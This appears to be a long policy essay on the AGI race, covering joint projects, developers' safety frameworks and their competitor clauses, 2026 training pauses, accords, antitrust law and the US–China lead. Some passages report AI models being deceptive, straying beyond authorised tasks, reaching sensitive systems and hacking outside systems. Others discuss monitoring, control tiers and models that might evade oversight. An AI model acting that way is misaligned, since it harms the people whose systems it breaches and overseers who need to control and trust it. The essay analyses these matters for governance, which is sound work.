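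*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) sketches a looser consortium whose members would keep their own laboratories but share their models. To become a core member, a developer might need to have a fifth of the leading laboratories' computing power and to build systems that score at least 80 per cent as well as the best. Core members would get one another's newest models at once, and weaker members would get them later. Before each large training run, a member would register its plans in a form nobody could alter afterwards. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours.

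This arrangement would remove much of the reason to race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every finding slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. The members of Young's consortium would be in nearly the same position. But an expelled member would still have its copies of the latest models, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Young's payoffs also include a penalty for falling behind rivals but none for losing control of an AGI. The scheme is therefore a plan for preventing conflict between developers, and it might even bring AGI sooner.

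A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be secret and controlled by one government, perhaps with close allies. The American commission that recommended such a programme in 2024 wanted to win the race rather than end it. A government project could quickly move staff and computers from capability research to safety, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But it is hard to keep a lead through secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the original project, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

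Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought have suggested a different precedent, Intelsat. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it invested. The United States began with 61 per cent, and its share fell as other countries joined. An AGI project run this way is more realistic than one in which every country has an equal say, because the American government would have less reason to refuse. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar AGI project might leave China in much the same position.

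Some people who want states to cooperate don't want them to build AGI together. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

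One objection to any joint project is that whoever runs it would have extraordinary power. When Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's direction, they could leave and start a competitor. If the world had only one AGI project, its staff and customers would have nowhere else to go if they disagreed with it. Several governments on its board might restrain one another, but only if they understood what the project was doing and could stop it.

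A single project could also make one mistake that affects everyone. By the first-attempt argument, one project trying to control an AGI is still safer than five. But this comparison depends on the joint project being as good at finding its faults as five competitors would be. Rivals have reasons to look for weaknesses that colleagues might prefer to ignore. For example, when OpenAI proposed perplexity as a limit on capability, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures showing what the measure would miss.

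A joint project could keep some of this rivalry among its own teams. The Manhattan Project worked on two bomb designs at once, and abandoned its plan for a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944 when measurements showed the design would not work. In 1952 the American government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Separate teams with different methods could examine one another's AGI designs without racing to deploy them, as long as their budgets and careers did not depend on finishing first.

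The most serious difficulty may be rivalry between states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows anyone's capability, the safety that teams choose is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. For a given *μ*, safety therefore depends only on the product of enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*). Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two governments with an enmity of 1. If merging American companies into a national project persuaded China to do the same, and enmity rose this much, there would be fewer rivals but no less danger. A rival might also attack such a project before it finished, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

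Adding certain competitors can improve the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can make private firms more cautious. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is working on something similar. Such a project would not need a monopoly or the agreement of every power.

A project that included both the United States and China would avoid the danger of a sharper race between them, but it is the hardest kind to set up. Two governments that trusted each other enough to build an AGI together could probably agree to limit their separate projects instead. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent while leaving three separate companies in place, which could keep finding one another's mistakes. The main advantage of a joint project over a common rule is that partners working in the same building would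 find it much harder to cheat.

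## Do developers' safety rules agree, and do they hold under competition?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every developer kept a promise like this, the race would end just as it became most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and a company that thinks it is the most careful is unlikely to decide that a rival qualifies.

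OpenAI and the other leading developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do when a model has them. The frameworks largely agree on which abilities are dangerous, but not on how a company should respond. Most also let a company do less if its competitors do less.

### What triggers action, and what happens then

The fifth 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company promised in August 2026 to revise it. Its two levels are High, which requires safeguards before a model's release, and Critical, which requires them during development too. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. Meta published its first framework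 in February 2025, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, published one in August 2025.

| Developer and date | Dangers with thresholds | Response at the highest threshold | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | More security, monitoring and alignment work, but no unconditional promise to stop | Risk reports include it |
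| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Rules apply to major internal agents |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, early work on misalignment | Safety case before release | Rules apply to large-scale use of models that automate AI research |
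| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stop development | Only a few experts get access |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Add safeguards until the model meets set test scores | Test scores apply mainly to release |

Meta added loss of control to its list of risks in 2026. Chinese developers have promised less. DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. These include testing models for weaknesses but set no level of danger at which a company must stop. The closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross.

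Even when two developers' frameworks cover the same danger, their thresholds can differ. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Each company would also consider its threshold passed if its models became good enough at research, whatever the pace. If the pace tripled, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, but OpenAI might not have. However, OpenAI has promised the stronger response, which is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, a log of all its critical development work, and regular alignment assessments, but it could keep training in the meantime.

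In November 2026, just before its shares went on sale, Anthropic said it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

Developers' rules differ most on loss of control. Under xAI's 2025 framework, a model passed if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a public test of honesty. OpenAI's main framework has no threshold for loss of control as such, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, does. It describes three tiers, which OpenAI calls mostly exploratory. In the top tier, a model is so stealthy that people who monitor its actions and written reasoning cannot reliably tell whether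 it is evading their control.

Tests are unlikely to reveal such a model. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a threshold as passed when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. The rule is sensible if the company applies it strictly, but it would then soon put every new model in the top tier, because no developer can entirely rule out that a capable model is hiding something.

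### What a company must show, and to whom

The frameworks increasingly call for arguments instead of test scores. A safety case, which aviation and nuclear regulators ask for, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging as models grow.

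Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows roughly what such an argument looks like. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the case, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also publishes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the report assesses whether Claude is hiding anything.

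Neither company says how strong the argument has to be. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that, without a stated level of assurance, this "isn't much of a commitment". One executive might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, while another insisted on one in a million. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

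For now, the companies judge their own compliance with their safety rules. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The people who can overrule the safety group also have to worry about revenue and competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta also make these decisions internally.

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and any of them could veto it, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The automatic pause may be the most useful of these changes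 because it works even when everyone is busy or reluctant to stop, whereas a veto depends on senior staff being willing to use it against their colleagues.

Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI says it will work with independent testers on some models "when available and feasible". Anthropic promises that once its models pass the threshold for automated research, at least one disinterested outside expert will review its risk reports. It has also begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September, but neither they nor the outside reviewers can block a model.

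### Clauses for a careless rival

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 version permits the release of more dangerous models with safeguards, and lets OpenAI weaken those safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

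The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the less careful company could never use the clause. But it does not stop a company from weakening its safeguards in response to a rival with no rules. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stop 20 per cent. If OpenAI judged the added risk small enough, it could lower its own figure to 21 per cent and still be the more protective of the two.

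OpenAI's clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help a terrorist achieves much less if the terrorist can already get help from a rival's model. It doesn't make sense for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled system doesn't make OpenAI's safer, and a second careless developer only adds another system that could escape. Yet the clause covers self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A better clause would apply only to dangers where a criminal could switch to another company's model.

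Anthropic's policy has changed more. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

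Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer with highly automated research protect its models well enough to resist well-resourced attackers and even its own chief executive. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone, but would follow them if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing so. Time magazine reported in February that the new policy also included a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

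The policy slightly overstates how strict the earlier commitments were when it says they applied "without regard to" what other developers did. A footnote in the October 2024 text already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and in 2026 this exception became the principle behind the whole document.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". The argument also does not fully justify continuing, because in Gan's model a company that slows down alone still reduces the chance of catastrophe. The model leaves out Anthropic's main concern, the influence a careful company loses by falling behind. But influence is hard to measure, and a company will be tempted to overestimate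 its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If a company can rewrite a promise shortly before having to keep it, the promise mostly describes the company's current intentions. An honest statement of intentions still has some value and is probably better than a strict promise that everyone expects the company to abandon.

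The other American developers never went as far as Anthropic's original pledge. Google DeepMind's framework says whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework had no clause on rivals, but its thresholds had much the same effect. They applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they would no longer apply once a competitor had released a model with the same ability.

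All these clauses respond to a real problem, but together they create another, because each company says it would be more careful if the others were, and none has said how it would check whether they are.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's framework faced its first serious test with Astra, the company's next model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development specifically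 because of cyber risk.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) went further, reporting that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also begun to monitor far more of its research. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and if staff cannot show within another 30 that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face,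 because the company had underestimated it.

This monitoring slows OpenAI down because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the tasks it covers. A competitor that skipped it could run about six tasks with the computing OpenAI uses for five.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as something OpenAI's framework required. The framework's wording is stricter and requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead wrote new security requirements within days or weeks and allowed any Astra work that met them to continue. It had expected to update the framework before any model came near this level, but the model arrived first. The rule was still useful because a threshold OpenAI had written more than a year earlier caused it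 to delay a valuable product, even if the company worked out the details as it went along.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal account that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. On 29 September, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models after further reports of agents reaching sensitive systems. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said that pausing both training and evaluation had hurt its competitive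 position.

Of these decisions, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint. A company can pause training to repair its security and lose only a little time. It loses more when it gives up a nearly finished product because of how that product behaved in tests.

Opposing pressures were also strong on the day of the September pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes OpenAI launching a range of more independent AI products while the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors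 who pay that much expect rapid growth.

Anthropic chose to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning protects the company if shareholders later sue over a pause, because they were told of the risk. But public shareholders can sell whenever growth disappoints, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay for computers and keep staff.

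Developers also kept releasing new models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, Google's fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was pausing general releases. Anthropic paused when it had the least to lose by doing so, three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, which was the highest-scoring public model when it came out.

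These events count against the claim that any company that slows down alone can no longer compete. OpenAI paused repeatedly between August and October, yet in November the research group Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's best public model. But the pauses lasted only weeks, which a company in a strong position can withstand, and nobody has yet tried to stop for a year while rivals carried on. The companies also chose when to pause and resume, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution came from the rules and how much from bad press over the summer.

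### The accord, the Paris Call and the law

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
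2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is how a bank or a large manufacturer manages serious risks, and it fills a gap, since OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. The accord also covers training, where the worst incidents of the summer occurred. But it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its four layers slows companies down or sets a level of danger at which they must stop. That may be why Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had publicly opposed a slowdown, could sign it alongside Amodei. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting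 responsibility.

No Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Microsoft or any of the smaller American laboratories. Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The technology news site The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which have accepted outside audits in Washington, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China.

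California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's own framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

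Under SB 53, a company decides what to put in its framework but can be fined for breaking it. The threat of fines could make voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to put their promises in other documents. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that satisfies the law, while its pledge to halt development at the Critical level is in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements outside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The state can therefore most easily enforce the documents that require the least of companies. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation.

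The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, go ahead only if a model stays within it, normally bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents.

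OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show compliance by other means. The code comes closer than any other shared rule to specifying when a developer must stop. But each company sets its own limit, and the Act mainly applies to models that reach the European market. OpenAI's legal framework covers models it has released, and internal ones only "in some cases". A developer could keep its most dangerous model inside the company, use it to build the next one, and face much weaker duties in Europe than if it sold access to customers.

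### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The companies could close these gaps by agreeing on one rule, but in the United States that could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the clearest violations. If four companies agreed to hold back their next models for three months, the arrangement would look much like a cartel. Customers would keep paying the same monthly fee for older products, while the companies would spend less on training and have no fear of losing business to one another.

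Good motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that nobody may defend such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could face the same objection, because their main argument for slowing down together is that competition makes AI more dangerous. Companies that cooperate for a good purpose can also be accused of abusing the arrangement. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay them, and the companies settled without admitting guilt.

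The law still allows any company to slow down by itself, and its rivals may follow if they decide to independently. Competitors may usually set technical standards together and share information about security threats. They may also campaign together for a law that would slow them all. They risk breaking the law if they promise one another to delay products or limit their training.

In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold talks about safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They were partly talking about different things, since OpenAI can pause a training run or admit evaluators without anybody's permission, but a joint limit on training may require it. The next month, OpenAI itself called for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part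 II*.

Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers can point out that Amodei proposed a slowdown and Altman agreed the same day. But courts require evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough for a case to proceed. Altman's only specific promise that day was to admit evaluators, which does not limit any company's output.

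Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a court found that a joint delay had cost each of 50 million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. Cautious lawyers will advise their clients not to meet with rivals. The White House Accord, which commits its signers to regular meetings on safety standards, gives them only limited legal protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval did not legalize a scheme by oil companies to support prices. A friendly administration can decline to prosecute, but it can't stop customers or state governments from suing.

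The case against an antitrust exemption starts from distrust of the companies that would use it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and argue that suitably structured safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Companies that meet to discuss when a model is safe to release will learn a lot about one another's plans, and may use the talks to delay a costly product or agree on a standard that a new competitor can't meet. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what existing law permits.

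Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share incident reports, common tests and safety research. It would not be enough for a promise to limit training, which is what would slow the race. An exemption might make such a promise legal, but it would not make the companies keep it, and they would still choose the terms. A law that imposed the limit itself would avoid both problems. Amodei, for example, suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next. If the leading companies agreed to that wait privately, their customers could sue them, but if Congress required it, the companies would be obeying the law and the government could enforce it.

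## How long is the lead, and could rivals verify a slowdown?

An American law could slow every American developer at once, but Chinese developers could carry on as before. Dario Amodei therefore accepts a limit on his own proposal. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Amodei fears, those projects would overtake them, run the risks the American companies had been trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance.

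A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. Suppose American developers working at full speed are 12 months from a danger point, where a system could escape their control, and the best Chinese developer is 9 months behind. At the same pace, the Chinese developer would get there in 21 months. The Americans could therefore take up to 21 months without falling behind, by working at about 57 per cent of full speed. This would give them nine more months for safety research but use up their lead.

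In this calculation the extra time always equals the lead, however far away the danger point is. A company three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor could stretch 52 weeks to 55, and three weeks is hardly enough to investigate one serious fault. The American companies have the nine-month lead as a group, but none of them can use it alone, because its American competitors would pass it long before a Chinese one did. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, is meant to solve this.

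Some people expect any developer to lose control at the danger point. They think a country would gain nothing by reaching that point first, so they have no reason to accept Amodei's limit. For everyone else, the length of the lead matters a great deal.

### Leads in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by 14 points a year, so five points represented about four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3).

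OpenAI caught up in about a week. By 17 November its GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as topping the index together. OpenAI already had a stronger model on the way that the public scores didn't show, since it could not have done four months of research in eight days.

Converting points into months is also uncertain. If progress has doubled to 28 points a year, a five-point lead equals only about two months. Small differences may not be real, either. Epoch puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent.

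The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download, most of which are Chinese, have been about four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. At the old rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier has either sped up or moved in jumps that make the average misleading.

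Other measures make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But a small percentage can represent a lot of time. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 is only 3 per cent below Fable 5.2's 174, yet that difference was equivalent to four months of progress at the old trend. The two per cent gap that Abiri cites as evidence that America's lead is disappearing could also represent more time than it suggests.

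In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own published results, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In outside testing by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 came third, behind the same two American models.

If the American lead is four to seven months, the 12 months in the example become 16 to 19. That is enough for one or several delays of the kind Anthropic has announced, but far short of the many years Eli Lifland thinks alignment needs.

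### Why public scores can mislead

A public score shows when a company released a model, which may be long after the company had it working. Suppose a Chinese developer's public models are seven months behind the American ones. If the Americans test each model for four months before release and the Chinese developer tests its own for one, the real lead is ten months (7 + 4 − 1). If the Chinese developer holds its models back longer than the Americans do, the real lead is shorter than seven months.

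Anthropic's pause on general releases makes this problem worse. A company that keeps training models but stops releasing them looks slower than it is, and its rivals may relax or panic depending on what they suspect. Anyone judging by public scores could also mistake reduced publicity for a real slowdown.

Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in, since one might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and better drones. A higher place on a ranking matters to national security only if it lets one side do something that the other can't counter. Hong found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, did real tasks from Epoch's work to the standard it expects of an employee. A lead of a few points on the index is therefore weak evidence of a military advantage.

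The hardest thing to measure is how much of China's progress depends on America's. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and can learn from what their competitors publish. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and research, a slower American release schedule would slow them too, and American companies could take more time without losing their lead. mtslive's *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign release derives from public American models. The essay calls its case speculative, but the measurement would be worth having because it might show that American companies can achieve much of what they want from a global agreement by slowing down together.

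### A lead in computers

Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks the US lead in computing power matters more than its lead in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Other figures from Epoch also suggest a large American lead. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

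The largest AI data centres differ almost as much. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest, but has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

More computers let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research speed rises less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable.

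This raises the earlier estimate of when the Chinese developer reaches the danger point from 21 months to about 32. It still needs 9 months to reach today's American level, but it will then need nearly 23 months for the remaining work, which would take the Americans 12 months at full speed. The American companies could also slow to China's pace and keep their lead indefinitely, and they would have computers left over for safety work.

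The record does not fit this very well. Over two years, a rival working at that slower pace would have fallen about 11 months further behind, but Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind on average. They may have made up the difference by copying or by using their chips more efficiently. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over research, which is plausible but mostly a prediction.

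Parrack considers several ways the advantage could fail. China could pool its computers in one project while American companies keep theirs apart, or export controls could break down during the slowdown. Theft is a greater danger, but he thinks a slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security. The slowdown might also set them back less than it seems, since OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to pauses and a cancelled release.

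### When AI does the research

The length of a lead may change as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude's share of this work, which people supervised, had risen to 26 per cent by August 2026. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

The rise is striking even if the exact figure is wrong. But a model may overrate work by other versions of itself, and the share of work it does doesn't directly measure the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the job would take 74 per cent as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would be ten times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check its work.

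Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, as expected if AI research were speeding up, but caution that this is only one data point.

In the simplest case, self-improvement leaves the lead in months unchanged. If each developer's speed depends only on how capable its current model is, a rival nine months behind reaches each level of capability nine months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But as progress speeds up, more happens in those nine months. A rival that is one generation of models behind when each generation takes nine months would be nine generations behind when each takes one month.

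An advantage in computing power would lengthen the lead, because AIs that do research need chips to run on. Theft would shorten it by more than before, since the thief would gain nine generations at once. A leader that waited 90 days before using each new model for research would lose three generations of its nine-generation lead to a rival that didn't wait. Faster research therefore makes a lead more valuable, but also more dangerous to use up without an agreement.

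### What inspectors could check

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, neither would have to finish its safety work before the other caught up. But each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that suitable technology would let both countries pace their research without trusting each other naively, as inspections did for nuclear weapons. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, are more cautious. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

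In their 1972 arms control agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could count launchers. The nearest equivalent to a launcher in AI is the chip.

| What inspectors could check | What they would learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and locations of chips | How much computing power each country has | Smuggled chips and old stock |
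| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Records of each chip's work | Whether a company is training a model or serving customers | Chips that nobody declared |
| Staff, plans and internal messages | What researchers are trying to build | Work outside the places they visit |

Large data centres are hard to hide. Using only satellite images and public sources, Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing and saw where villages had been demolished to make room for it. A government with spy satellites could learn more.

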